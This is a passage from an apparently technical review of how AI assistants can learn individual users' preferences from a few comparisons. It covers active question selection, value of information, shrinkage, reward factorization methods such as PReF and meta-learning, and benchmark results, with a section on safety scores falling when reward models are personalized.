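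The algorithm also requires pairs built to specification. Imaginary flights are easy to construct this way because their price and duration can take any value. Writing two paragraphs of advice that differ in warmth by an exact amount, and in nothing else, is much harder.

### Rules for choosing a question

Active query selection means choosing the next question by how much we expect to learn from the answer. The simplest rule is to split the remaining possibilities in half. In the point-sharing game, three of the four characters would take 4 points when the other player loses 2, so that question often leaves three candidates. Only the utilitarian and selfish characters would take 2 points when the other player gains 4, so that question always leaves two. Only the selfish and competitive characters would take 2 points when the other player loses 4, so asking this next separates whichever two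 remain and identifies the character.

Halving works well when all the possibilities are equally likely and all the answers are reliable. Otherwise, it is better to choose the question with the most expected information, which is the uncertainty about the answer minus the part due to slips. Suppose, as before, that users want either brief or detailed answers and pick the kind they want 80% of the time. If the two types of user are equally common, a user is equally likely to pick either answer, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. Slips account for H(0.2) = 0.72 bits of that, so the expected information is 0.28 bits.

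If 80% of users want brevity, the chance of a detailed pick is only 0.32, so the uncertainty about the answer falls to H(0.32) = 0.90 bits. Slips still account for 0.72 bits of that, so the same question gives only 0.18 bits of information about what the user wants. The observer learns less because they can already guess what most users want.

That figure is an average over the two possible answers. A brief pick leaves a 6% chance that the user wants detail, which lowers the observer's uncertainty from 0.72 bits to 0.32. A detailed pick raises it to 1 bit, because it offsets the observer's earlier belief that the user probably wanted brevity and leaves the odds at 50–50.

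A rule for choosing questions should subtract the unpredictability caused by slips. If two answers are nearly identical, users will choose between them at random and pick each half the time. The outcome is then as hard to predict as it can be, so a rule that selects questions only for unpredictability would choose this one, even though it reveals nothing about users' values.

Some methods for language models combine halving with an allowance for mistaken answers. *Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (Oh, Lee and Ok, 2024) presents a method that picks the pair of responses for which the current posterior puts the chance of each being preferred closest to 50%. After each answer, the method lowers the probability of every set of weights that the answer contradicts, but never to zero, so later answers can restore a possibility that one mistake made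 unlikely. Reward factorization, which builds on other users' comparisons, also chooses its questions by how uncertain the system is.

A question is useful to an assistant only if the answer could change which response it sends. The value of information is the expected utility of the best decision after hearing the answer, minus the expected utility of the best decision now. A question is worth asking if this value outweighs the time and effort it takes.

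Suppose sending the kind of answer a user wants has a utility of 1 and sending the other kind has a utility of 0. If 80% of users want brief answers, the assistant sends brief answers and has an expected utility of 0.80. It could first ask a new user to choose between a brief answer and a detailed one. If the user picked the brief answer, the assistant would still send brief answers. If the user picked the detailed one, the user would be equally likely to want either kind, so switching to detailed answers would not help. The comparison provides 0.18 bits of information about what the user wants, but it doesn't raise expected utility because neither pick would give the assistant a reason to switch.

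The same question can be very useful when the stakes are different. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a brief answer to someone who needed detail is five times as bad as a detailed answer to someone who wanted brevity. Without asking, the assistant does best by sending everyone detailed answers, and its average loss is 0.80. If it asks and sends what each user picks, the average loss falls to 0.36. Of that, 0.16 comes from users who want brevity but pick the detailed answer by mistake, and 0.20 from users who need detail but pick the brief one by mistake.

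*A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) points out a flaw in considering one question at a time. If no single answer could change the decision, a system that looks only one question ahead will never ask anything, even when two or three questions together would be valuable. The brief-or-detailed example has this problem when the stakes are equal. One question is worth nothing, but two detailed picks in a row raise the chance that the user wants detail to 0.80, which is enough to justify switching to detailed answers. An assistant that asks a second question only if the first pick is detailed, and switches only if the second pick is detailed too, sends the right kind of answer 90% of the time instead of 80%. It asks an average of 1.32 questions per user.

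Boutilier gives an example with six outcomes arranged in a ring. The user likes two neighboring outcomes and dislikes the other four. A seventh outcome is safe and fairly good. The system can choose the safe outcome or gamble on a neighboring pair, and the gamble is better only if the system has found the right pair. The answer to any single question leaves at least two pairs possible, so a system that looks only one step ahead asks nothing and chooses the safe outcome. A system that plans a sequence of questions can find the right pair.

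Planning ahead takes a lot of computation, because the system has to consider every possible answer to every possible sequence of questions. Boutilier used an approximation, which sometimes got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions. Looking two or three steps ahead may be a reasonable compromise when the system can ask only five questions.

All of this assumes a trustworthy prior. Without one, a system can guard against the worst case. Wang and Boutilier, in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, choose questions that reduce the largest loss the user could suffer from the system's current recommendation, given the answers so far. This avoids relying on a wrong prior, but the system may use up questions on preferences that hardly anyone has.

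### From medical decisions to language models

The value-of-information rule was tested early on in medicine. Prenatal tests can detect Down's syndrome but raise the risk of miscarriage, so the best choice depends on how a woman weighs that information against the risk. Doctors often used a single utility function for all patients, which led them to recommend testing to every woman over 35. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, wanted to fit the advice to each woman without interviewing her for hours.

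They built a prior from the utilities of 51 pregnant women and updated it after each answer. The questions were standard gambles, which offer a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble between the best and worst ones. For example, a patient might say whether they would take a pill that cures their condition with probability p and otherwise kills them painlessly. The program asked the question with the highest value of information and stopped once its expected loss from giving the wrong advice was small enough.

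The model had 108 possible outcomes, but the program needed only 2.3 to 3.9 questions on average, depending on the woman's age. The average loss was 0.01 to 0.04, on a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. With a stricter stopping rule, the program needed 5.9 to 9.0 questions, and the average loss fell to between 0.001 and 0.015. These results come from utilities the women had already reported, so they don't include mistakes a woman might make when answering the program's questions.

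The questions were also easier to answer than ones that ask for someone's exact utility, which lead to close calls, where people are least consistent. Chajewska and colleagues asked about the points at which the medical advice would change, and these were usually far from the woman's own point of indifference. The first question was on average 0.41 away from it, on a scale from 0 to 1. A system that only has to make a decision can often avoid the questions that people answer badly.

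Market researchers took a more geometric approach. In conjoint analysis, they work out how much weight people give each feature of a product by asking them to choose between versions of it. *Fast Polyhedral Adaptive Conjoint Estimation*, by Toubia, Simester and colleagues, treats all the weights that fit a person's answers so far as a polyhedron, a solid with flat faces. Each new answer cuts a piece off, and the method designs questions to shrink the rest as fast as possible. *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, by Toubia, Hauser and Simester, applied the approach to the design of executive education programs, with 354 people choosing among four programs at a time on the web.

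Cutting a solid in half is efficient only if the person answers correctly. One wrong answer cuts off the piece that contains the true weights, and no later answer can bring it back. If each answer is right 80% of the time, ten answers in a row will all be right only 11% of the time. *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* addressed this by building response errors and prior knowledge into the choice of questions. Wei, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility*, note that nobody had shown that the original method, which assumes error-free answers, always narrows down to a single set of weights. They propose a variant that provably does, under the same assumption.

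All of these methods need an expert to list the features first. Language models loosened that requirement because they can write questions about almost anything. In 2023, GATE used a language model to interview users in free-form text, with open questions or examples the model made up. OPEN, published by Handa and colleagues in 2024, used a language model to propose the features and word the questions, and a Bayesian calculation to choose which features to ask about. Oh and colleagues object that OPEN's questions are coarse because they compare only whether a feature is present or absent. A user who likes a little humor, for example, would have trouble saying so.

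*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) describes UserAlign, a method that does not need features people can name. When a user makes a request, a generative model produces a pool of responses, and another model turns each one into a list of numbers. UserAlign tracks which weights on those numbers fit the user's choices so far. In each round, it shows the user the response that currently looks best and the one that could beat it by the most under any weights not yet ruled out. It stops when no response in the pool could beat the current favorite by more than a set margin.

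A cautious version of UserAlign, which allows for mistaken choices, narrows the possible weights slowly. The main version treats every choice as error-free and discards all weights that contradict it. If no weights are left, it uses the single best fit. Pădurean and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that preferences are usually clear and stable during a short session on one task.

The UserAlign study had 960 participants, half of whom answered UserAlign's questions and half of whom answered random ones. For each request, the system had a pool of 20 answers to a question about food or 40 images for a creative task. Each person compared 10 pairs of answers or 20 pairs of images from the pool, then compared the response the system had selected for them with the generative model's default response. The table shows how often people preferred the selected response when they followed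 their own tastes.

| Task and number of comparisons | Random response | Best response after random questions | Best response after UserAlign's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food, 5 comparisons | 44% | 73% | 79% |
| Food, 10 comparisons | 44% | 77% | 86% |
| Images, 10 comparisons | 42% | 78% | 80% |
| Images, 20 comparisons | 42% | 79% | 82% |

Most of the improvement came from asking any questions at all. Five random comparisons about food raised the figure by 29 points, and choosing the comparisons added 6 more. Each figure in the last two columns comes from 120 sessions and has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so none of the four gaps between random and chosen questions is clear on its own. All four favor UserAlign, and the gaps were larger, at 6 to 11 points, when participants played a character described to them instead of following their own tastes. The character's preferences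 may have been simpler and more consistent than the participants' own.

The participants must sometimes have picked the response they liked less, yet UserAlign still did well. One likely reason is that people make this mistake mostly when they like both responses about equally, so the wrong choice does little harm. The same mistakes would do more harm in a system meant to learn lasting values, because it would apply the mistaken weights to other requests. UserAlign avoids this by starting again with every request, but this also means it learns nothing it can use for the next one.

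### When chosen questions do no better than random ones

Choosing the next question from earlier answers works only if those answers are a good guide to the person. In a 2024 paper on active learning, Keswani and colleagues simulated people who changed their preferences partway through, made decisions in a way the learner's model could not represent, or gave noisy answers. Moral psychology suggests that all three problems are common.

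Each simulated person had a utility function with 3 to 15 features. In most tests, the weight on each feature was drawn at random between −1 and 1. The learner asked the person to make 5 to 50 comparisons, fitted a weighted sum to the answers, and then predicted the person's choices in 1,000 new comparisons. The researchers averaged the results over 50 simulated people in each setting.

One study compared random questions with two active methods of choosing questions. The first, called the boundary method here, asks the comparison that the current model predicts will be closest to a tie. The second, a Bayesian method, asks the comparison expected to give the most information. When preferences were stable, both active methods were more accurate than random questions.

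#### Changing preferences

In the first set of simulations, simulated people changed their preferences once, after 10, 20 or 30 comparisons. Some kept only the feature that had mattered most to them, and others kept only a random one. A third group went from using one feature to using all of them, and a fourth switched to entirely new weights. The first kind of change resembles the study of 404 people's kidney decisions, where the steadiest participants came to rely on fewer features over time.

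With five features, the Bayesian method adapted well when people's priorities changed. If they narrowed down to their most important feature after 10 comparisons, the method was again outperforming random questions within another 10. After a switch to entirely new weights, this took up to 20 comparisons. The boundary method recovered more slowly.

With ten features, the advantage disappeared. When people narrowed down to one feature after 20 or 30 comparisons, both active methods did no better than random questions for the rest of the session, and sometimes did worse. The same happened when people switched to new weights. Active methods keep asking questions designed for the person's old preferences, a bias that random questions don't have. The active methods would recover with enough further questions, but they are meant for situations where few questions can be asked.

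#### The wrong kind of model

The second set of simulations kept preferences stable but had people decide in ways that a simple weighted sum could not capture. Some followed if-then rules, such as giving priority to patients over 50 without caring about their exact age. With only a few features, both active methods were about as accurate as random questions, or less accurate. The Bayesian method was slightly better after 30 comparisons when there were many features.

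Other simulated people let one feature change the importance of another, for instance by caring more about a patient's dependents if the patient was young. Active methods still helped when such interactions were few compared with the number of features. In a third variation, people used features that the learner could not see. As more features were hidden, every method became less accurate and choosing questions helped less.

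The missing features are probably the most serious problem for an AI assistant. A kidney comparison lists everything the participant knows about the patients. An assistant's user may pick an answer because of a deadline, an earlier conversation or a bad experience with similar advice, and the assistant usually sees none of these.

#### Noisy answers

Keswani and colleagues simulated two kinds of noise. In one, people had fixed weights but made random errors when comparing utilities, so they made most of their mistakes when the options had similar utilities. The Bayesian method still outperformed random questions when this noise was large, though at one fairly high level it took about 20 comparisons to do so. The boundary method helped only when the noise was small, as one would expect, because it seeks out near-ties, which people answer least reliably.

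In the other kind of noise, people's weights varied from one question to the next around a stable average. At almost every noise level, neither active method did better than random questions. Once the variation was larger than the typical size of the weights, no method revealed much about them.

Real people seem to show both kinds of noise. Participants in the kidney studies mostly changed their answers on close calls, which fits the first kind. But the unsteady group in the larger study also changed how much weight they gave to each feature, which looks more like the second. Choosing which questions to ask may therefore help most with people who are already fairly easy to predict.

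#### What to do instead

Some of these problems have technical fixes. A learner can give less weight to early answers if it expects people to change their minds, or allow for interactions between features if it expects them. But Keswani and colleagues point out that most of these fixes require knowing in advance what will go wrong. Their results also come entirely from simulated people. Nobody has yet run the equivalent experiment with real participants, giving each person either random or actively chosen questions about a moral dilemma.

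The case for adapting questions to each person is weaker when there are only five questions. The first question can't depend on any earlier answer, and the second depends on a single answer that may be a mistake. In the simulations, several of the gains appeared only after 20 or 30 comparisons. UserAlign's results with five food comparisons are more encouraging, but the system only had to choose among 20 answers to one question.

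Random questions are also an easy baseline to beat. Keswani and colleagues suggest a harder one, a fixed list of questions that were informative about earlier participants. Everyone would get the same list, so a mistaken early answer could not affect which questions came later, and researchers could drop pairs that everyone answers the same way. In a short session, such a list might capture much of the benefit of active selection. Researchers would need data about other people to write it, because only that data can show how people's preferences differ.

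## How does data about other people make a few answers go further?

Besides helping to choose questions, data about other people shows how much people usually differ and which preferences tend to go together. An observer who knows this can judge how much to read into one answer and use an answer on one subject to guess the person's view on another.

### Shrinkage

Suppose an assistant is learning how formal a user likes its answers to be, on a scale where the average user is at 0. Users' true positions on the scale have a variance of 1. Each answer a user gives has a noise variance of 4, partly because people are inconsistent and partly because some requests call for more formality than others. If both kinds of variation follow a bell curve, the best estimate of a user's position after n answers gives the average of those answers a weight of

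n / (n + 4)

and gives the remaining weight to the population average. The 4 is the noise variance divided by the variance between people. Statisticians call this pull towards the population average shrinkage.

The table shows the estimate for a user whose answers average 2. It also shows the average squared error, across all users, of three approaches: trusting the user's answers alone, assuming everyone is average, and combining the two.

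| Answers | Weight on the user's own answers | Estimate if the answers average 2 | Error, own answers only | Error, population average only | Error, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 1.11 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 1.67 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.17 |

After one answer, an assistant that relied only on that answer would have four times the error of one that ignored it and relied only on data about other people. The two errors would be equal after four answers. Combining the user's answers with the data about other people gives a lower error than using either alone, however many answers there are.

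In this example, the population average counts for as much as four of the user's own answers. If people differed less, with a variance of 0.25, it would count for as much as 16 answers, and five answers from the user would get a weight of 0.24. With a variance of 4, it would count for as much as one answer, and the user's five would get a weight of 0.83. The right weight for five answers therefore depends on how much people disagree about the subject, which can't be estimated from those five answers. The relatives who predicted patients' treatment choices seem to have given too little weight to the population average, since they would often have done better to predict the most common answer.

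Shrinkage lowers the average error, but it doesn't help everyone. After five answers, the estimate for a user whose true position is 2 averages 1.11, so people with unusual tastes have to give the most answers before an assistant suits them.

Data about other people also lets one answer inform the estimates of several preferences. Suppose that people who like formal answers tend to dislike jokes, with a correlation of −0.6, and that liking for jokes also has a variance of 1. A single answer of 2 on formality then moves the formality estimate to 0.40 and the jokes estimate to −0.24, even though the person was not asked about jokes.

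A hierarchical model estimates how much values vary across a population and where each person falls within it, both at the same time. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) applied one to people's judgments about whom a self-driving car should spare. The model estimated a person's moral weights from a few answers by also using what that person's group tended to think.

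### Reward factorization

In the formality example, someone had already decided to measure formality. Reward factorization instead uses many users' comparisons to learn which dimensions to measure, then describes each new user with a short list of weights on those dimensions. Shenfeld and colleagues call their version PReF.

Many users first judge the same pairs of responses. Their choices form a grid with a row for each user, a column for each pair, and a 1 wherever the user picked the first response. If tastes have a simple structure, many rows will look alike, and a few patterns mixed in different proportions will roughly reproduce the whole grid. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, finds those patterns.

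The developers then train a neural network to predict from the text how strongly a response shows each pattern. The network can compute these predictions, called base rewards, even for responses that nobody has judged. Finally, they train the network and the users' weights together to make the choices in the grid as likely as possible under the Bradley–Terry model.

A user's utility for a response is a weighted sum, as in the flight example:

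U(response) = λ₁φ₁ + λ₂φ₂ + … + λⱼφⱼ

The φs are the base rewards, which are the same for everyone, and the λs are the user's own weights. Shenfeld and colleagues used six or eight base rewards. When they asked GPT-4 to label the main patterns in one set, its labels included "Informal vs. Formal". Suppose a user has a weight of 1.5 on detail and −0.5 on formality. If response A scores 1 higher than response B on both, A's utility is higher by 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, and the user has a 0.73 chance of picking A.

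For a new user, the network stays fixed and only the weights are unknown. PReF estimates the weights that make the user's choices most likely, using logistic regression. A penalty on large weights keeps the estimate from changing too much after one or two answers. The penalty is a kind of shrinkage, but it pulls the weights towards zero, which represents a user with no preferences, rather than towards the average user's weights.

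PReF picks the first pair of responses at random. After each answer, it finds the most uncertain combination of weights and generates two responses that differ mainly in that respect. If the first few pairs differed mostly in length, for example, the next pair might differ in formality. Once it has estimated the weights, the system can generate several responses and send the one with the highest utility, or steer the language model as it writes. Neither method requires retraining the model.

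#### Results with simulated users

Most of the evidence for PReF comes from simulated users. In one dataset, GPT-4o simulated 84 users, each with two traits, such as liking concise responses and liking humorous ones. After five answers from a new user, PReF predicted that user's choices better than a pooled reward model did. A reward model trained only on one user's answers needed more than 500 comparisons to reach its full accuracy.

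Shenfeld and colleagues also compared PReF with two other methods that use data about other people. PAL places each user at an ideal point in a shared space, like the map of dishes in the previous section. Variational preference learning (VPL) uses a neural network to compress a user's answers into a short description. The table shows how often each method's responses beat those of the unpersonalized model.

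| Method | After 5 answers | After 10 answers | After 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| VPL | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| PAL | 56% | 59% | 61% |

PReF also needed fewer answers when it selected which pairs to ask about, doing as well after 15 answers as it did after more than 40 with random pairs.

A second test used profiles from PRISM, a dataset in which about 1,500 people from around the world rated responses from language models. Two people rarely judged the same pair of responses, so Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4o fill in the missing judgments from the participants' profiles. PReF's responses won 77% of the time after five answers and 80% after ten, compared with 62% for responses based on instructions that the participants had written for themselves. The result is less striking than it sounds because a language model standing in for the participants decided which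 responses won.

#### Results with real users

The test with real people was much smaller. Twenty-eight volunteers, all graduate students or postdocs in science and engineering at Harvard and MIT, each compared 30 pairs of responses. PReF learned from each volunteer's first 15 choices. In the other 15 pairs, one response was GPT-4o's default answer and the other was the same answer revised to suit the volunteer. Volunteers preferred the revised version 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. Some preferred it almost every time, while others were close to indifferent.

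The figure in the abstract is ten answers per user, but this result used 15. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from personalization, because the study did not include a version revised to suit the average volunteer. If most graduate students prefer slightly more confident answers than GPT-4o's default, a single revision for all of them would also have won more than half the time.

### Starting from the typical user

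PReF learns a set of features but assumes nothing in advance about how a new user weighs them. Meta-learning also learns a starting point for new users. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a version called Meta Reward Modeling, which uses the same kind of weighted sum as PReF but trains it differently.

The training treats each existing user as if they were new. It takes a tenth of the user's comparisons and moves the weights one small step from a shared starting point to fit those comparisons better. Then it checks how well the adjusted weights predict the other nine tenths. Finally, it changes the starting point and the base rewards so that the same small step would have led to better predictions. This last stage puts more emphasis on users whose choices are still hard to predict after the step.

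For a real new user, the method likewise takes one or a few small steps from the shared starting point. The weights can't move far in so few steps, so the method keeps each user's weights close to a typical user's. This constraint seems to matter. When Cai and colleagues kept the base rewards but learned each user's weights separately, accuracy for new PRISM users fell from 64.9% to 63.1%, below the 64.2% of a pooled model.

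Few-shot preference optimization (FSPO) applies meta-learning to the assistant itself. It trains the language model to adapt its responses to a user based on a few of that user's comparisons, without a separate reward model to score the responses. Cai and colleagues personalized the reward model instead, and they measured only how well it predicted choices, not whether users liked the responses it would lead to.

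### Keeping track of uncertainty

PReF and Meta Reward Modeling both produce a single set of weights, whether the user has given one answer or fifty. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps a distribution over the user's possible tastes. Its method, variational reward factorization, turns each comparison into a rough estimate of the user's position in a shared space and a measure of how reliable that estimate is. It then averages the estimates, giving more weight to the more reliable ones. The distribution narrows as the number of comparisons grows.

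The same space contains 8 or 12 typical styles learned from other users, such as "conversational and natural", each with its own base reward. The method gives each user a mixture of these styles, with more weight on those closer to that user. Even a user who has made only one comparison therefore gets a taste that resembles other people's.

When the styles in a user's mixture disagree about a pair of responses, the method moves its prediction towards 50%. If the average utility gap is 2 and the styles agree, the predicted chance that the user prefers the higher-utility response is 88%. If the average gap is the same but its variance across styles is 4, the chance falls to 78%.

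This improved calibration for PRISM users, with an average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy of 2.7 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for a pooled model. On a dataset of people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, calibration was better than the pooled model's when each training user supplied 100 comparisons, but slightly worse with 150.

### How much accuracy do these methods add?

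The next table shows how often each method correctly predicted which of two responses a new user preferred. The Reddit rows use the version with 150 comparisons per training user.

| Method and dataset | Users | Comparisons from each new user | Personalized | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational reward factorization, PersonalLLM | Simulated | 9 | 95.1% | 90.5% |
| PReF, PersonalLLM | Simulated | 9 | 81.1% | 90.5% |
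| Variational reward factorization, PRISM | Real | About 10 | 61.6% | 60.2% |
| Meta Reward Modeling, PRISM | Real | From about 3 conversations | 65.2% | 64.2% |
| Variational reward factorization, Reddit summaries | Real | 50 | 62.4% | 60.4% |
| Meta Reward Modeling, Reddit summaries | Real | 50 | 69.8% | 68.2% |

With real users, personalization added between 1 and 2 points. Part of that small gain may not come from personalization, because the best version of Meta Reward Modeling used a newer pretrained reward model than most of its competitors did. With the older one, Meta Reward Modeling reached 64.9% on PRISM, 0.7 points above the pooled model.

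The choice of pooled model made a bigger difference. Cai and colleagues started from a reward model already trained on a large amount of preference data, and their pooled model scored 64.2% on PRISM. Lee and colleagues started from a small general-purpose language model, and their pooled model scored 60.2%. The two teams prepared the data differently, so the comparison is imperfect, but a better estimate of what people in general like may help more than a few facts about the individual.

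Each method also tends to do best in its own developers' tests. With five answers, PReF beat the pooled model in Shenfeld and colleagues' tests, but Lee and colleagues found that it did much worse than the pooled model for new simulated users, and they left it out of some later comparisons because its results were unstable. PAL was slightly better than the pooled model in one team's PRISM tests and almost 3 points worse in the other's. The shrinkage towards zero may explain some of PReF's poor results, because a pooled model starts with the average user's tastes, while PReF has to learn them again from each person's answers.

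Lee and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons from each new PRISM user between one and nine. Their method was the most accurate at every number, and its lead over PAL, the next best, was largest, at 1.9 points, with a single comparison. This is what we would expect from shrinkage, because a good prior matters most when there is little other evidence.

Meta Reward Modeling was right only 38% of the time for the tenth of PRISM users it predicted worst. That is worse than guessing, but it doesn't show that some users have tastes the method can't learn, because PRISM has few test comparisons per user. If every user had nine, as in Lee and colleagues' version of the data, and all were equally predictable at 65%, chance alone would bring accuracy for the bottom tenth down to about 37%.

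### Why simulated users flatter these methods

The gain of 4.6 points on PersonalLLM shrank to 1.4 on PRISM, although the method and the number of comparisons were almost the same. One reason is that PersonalLLM's simulated users don't contradict themselves. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Personalization Meets Reality* that synthetic datasets are perfectly consistent by construction. By the limits in the previous section, five answers can separate up to 32 kinds of people if they are perfectly consistent, but only about four if they match a person's real preference 86% of the time.

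Users' inconsistency also makes a method's improvement look smaller than it is. If users depart from their usual answers 14% of the time at random, a method that predicts those usual answers 4.6 points better will score only 3.3 points better on the answers they actually give (4.6 × (0.86 − 0.14)). The gain would shrink further because the method would also have to learn from similarly unreliable answers.

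Simulated users also tend to fit the method's assumptions exactly. PersonalLLM gives each user a random weighting of ten existing reward models, so a user's preferences really are a weighted sum of a few base rewards. In the version in the table, nearly all of a user's weight falls on one of the ten models. The 2,000 users are therefore roughly ten types of people, and a handful of answers can narrow down a user's type considerably. The comparisons are also easy, because each pairs the response that the user scores highest out of eight with the one they score lowest.

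PReF's 84 simulated users are even simpler. Each has two preferences, both stated in the instructions to GPT-4o. A real user may want a short answer about train times and a long one about a diagnosis, and may not know beforehand which they will want.

Researchers know the exact preferences of simulated users, so they can check whether a method's failures come from poor inferences or too little evidence. They can also deliberately make these users inconsistent, as Keswani and colleagues did in their simulations of active learning. A high score with perfectly consistent users mainly shows that a method works when its assumptions hold.

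### How much room is there for personalization?

A personalized method can't add much if people mostly agree. Dong and colleagues define the room for personalization as the gap between a pooled model's accuracy and the upper limit set by individual users' consistency.

One study tested eight methods on three datasets. In the first, P-SOUPS, language models played users with deliberately opposed tastes, who disagreed about every comparison. The second dataset used eight simulated users from PersonalLLM, who disagreed about 87% of comparisons. The third contained real people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. It used the five annotators who had made the most choices, and they disagreed about 49% of comparisons.

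The majority's choice matched each real annotator's 81% to 87% of the time. Dong and colleagues doubt that human consistency exceeds 0.9, which would leave 3 to 9 points for personalization to gain. This is only a rough estimate, because the 0.9 comes from a reliability measure for survey questionnaires. In P-SOUPS, the majority's choice matched individual users' choices 51% to 59% of the time. Those users were perfectly consistent, so there were more than 40 points to gain.

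The results followed the same pattern. When users strongly disagreed, the gap between the best and worst methods reached 36%. On the Reddit summaries, all but one of the methods, including the pooled model, did about equally well. The exception showed a language model three of the user's past choices and asked it to predict the next. Its accuracy was close to chance on all three datasets, perhaps because the language model was small.

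Dong and colleagues also tested methods on new users, with 30, 100 or 300 comparisons from each. Group preference optimization (GPO), a meta-learning method that predicts a user's next choice from their past ones, came close to the accuracy of models trained on about 100,000 comparisons from a single user. Using the reward model of the most similar existing user was barely better than using the pooled model. Even 30 comparisons is far more than most people would give an assistant, and these users were simulated. When Cai and colleagues tried GPO on real PRISM users, it scored 64.2%, the same as the pooled model.

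### Are people's tastes really that simple?

All of these methods assume that a few numbers can describe a person's tastes. One way to check is to add base rewards until accuracy stops improving. Shenfeld and colleagues found little improvement beyond six on their simulated version of PRISM. Lee and colleagues got the best results with eight or twelve, depending on the dataset, while Cai and colleagues found that two were enough.

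With a single base reward, a user's weight can strengthen, weaken or reverse everyone's shared ranking, but can't produce a different one. Yet Cai and colleagues found only a slight improvement when they went from one base reward to two, so their data may contain too little information about each user to support a richer description. The lower numbers don't show that human taste has only two dimensions, because a few conversations would reveal only the largest one or two even if a person's tastes had fifty.

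#### When can other users' data teach the right features?

In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) asks what other users' data must contain for this approach to work. He assumes that tastes vary along a few dimensions that nobody knows in advance. The system shows responses to a fixed group of users, learns from their choices, and loses utility whenever the response it ranks highest for a user isn't the best one for that user.

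Kang proves that if users differ enough for their weights to cover every direction in which a change to the base rewards could alter which response is best for someone, even a simple learner that always acts on its current best guess loses only a limited amount of utility in total, however long it runs. Otherwise, the worst-case loss for any learner in a broad class grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds.

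If no user in the data cares whether an answer is funny, the system can't learn to recognize humor from their comparisons, and it will have no way to describe a later user who does care. The approach therefore depends on disagreement between users, which pooled training treats as noise. Users disagree enough if their weights vary in every direction, which takes at least as many users as there are base rewards.

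The theorem is about the long run, and it doesn't show that a few answers are enough for a new user. In Kang's simulation, ten users with ten-dimensional tastes together supplied 400,000 comparisons. The theorem also requires each user to have a clear favorite among the possible responses. Kang acknowledges that the practical evidence is mixed and cites a 2025 study by Rezk and colleagues in which unpersonalized models often matched or beat personalized ones.

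#### Preferences about content

A few dimensions may be enough to describe the style a person prefers, but not what they want to know. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests preferences about content with 2,830 questions on the arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user and paired with a list of points that user wanted the answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, wrote one response that covered the points and another that avoided them. Human annotators rated how well each response met the user's needs on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was about 4.9 for responses that covered the points and 1.5 for those that avoided them.

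Without any information about the user, the best reward model, which was also Gemini 3 Flash, picked the right response 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject. This is partly because many of the points would matter to anyone. The annotators also rated the rejected responses somewhat lower for general quality, at 4.3 to 4.7 compared with about 4.9 or higher for the right ones, so a model could often find the right response without knowing who had asked.

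Methods designed for personalization did worse. VPL and GPO scored between 58% and 68%, and PAL scored 49% to 51%, which is no better than guessing. The test was hard because these methods had trained on different data and the benchmark has only one question per user. Still, the results suggest that weights on a few general features don't help much when a user wants specific content.

Adding the user's past questions to the prompt made general reward models less accurate. Ma and colleagues trained a separate model to turn those questions into a list of points the user would probably want covered. With this list, accuracy recovered and often rose above its level without any user data. It was nearly perfect with the user's true list. The reward models could therefore identify a suitable answer when given what the user wanted, and the difficulty was inferring that from the user's history.

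Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Rethinking Personalized Generation* by sampling many responses to each request. Larger samples contained responses closer to what the user had actually written, but general reward models usually failed to pick out the best one. A small model that also used the user's past writing selected better responses and matched methods that need labelled comparisons. For some tasks, a person's existing writing may be better evidence than a few more choices between two responses.

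### Losses in safety and reasoning

Fitting a model to one person can damage what it learned from everyone else. Dong and colleagues took a reward model already trained in safety and reasoning, trained it further on one user's comparisons at a time, and tested it on RewardBench, a general test of reward models. For the simulated users in P-SOUPS and PersonalLLM, the model predicted preferences much better after this training, but its safety and reasoning scores fell by up to 20%. With the real Reddit annotators, neither its predictions nor these scores changed much, probably because there was little personal taste to learn.

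This is probably because a comparison between a formal and a casual response contains no information about safety. If further training weakens the model's ability to recognize a dangerous answer, the user's comparisons won't correct it. Real users with strongly opposed tastes might cause the same problem, but Dong and colleagues had no such users to test.

PReF and Meta Reward Modeling should be less prone to this kind of damage because they leave the base rewards fixed and adjust only a few weights for each new user. They could still go wrong if one of the base rewards tracks caution. A user who picked a few confident answers for their style might then end up with a low weight on that reward. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their method sets no safety limits on what it learns from a user. They suggest adding limits during training or checking the personalized results with a safety model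 shared by all users.

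## How much of what sets a person apart can language models predict?

Reward factorization and similar methods describe each user with a few numbers. A developer can also give a language model a written description of the person, called a persona, and have it answer new questions as that person would. When the persona represents one real person, researchers often call the result a digital twin. Some personas contain answers to hundreds of questions, far more than most assistants will have about a user, so they show how well a model can predict an individual when it has plenty of evidence.

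### Why high accuracy can mean little

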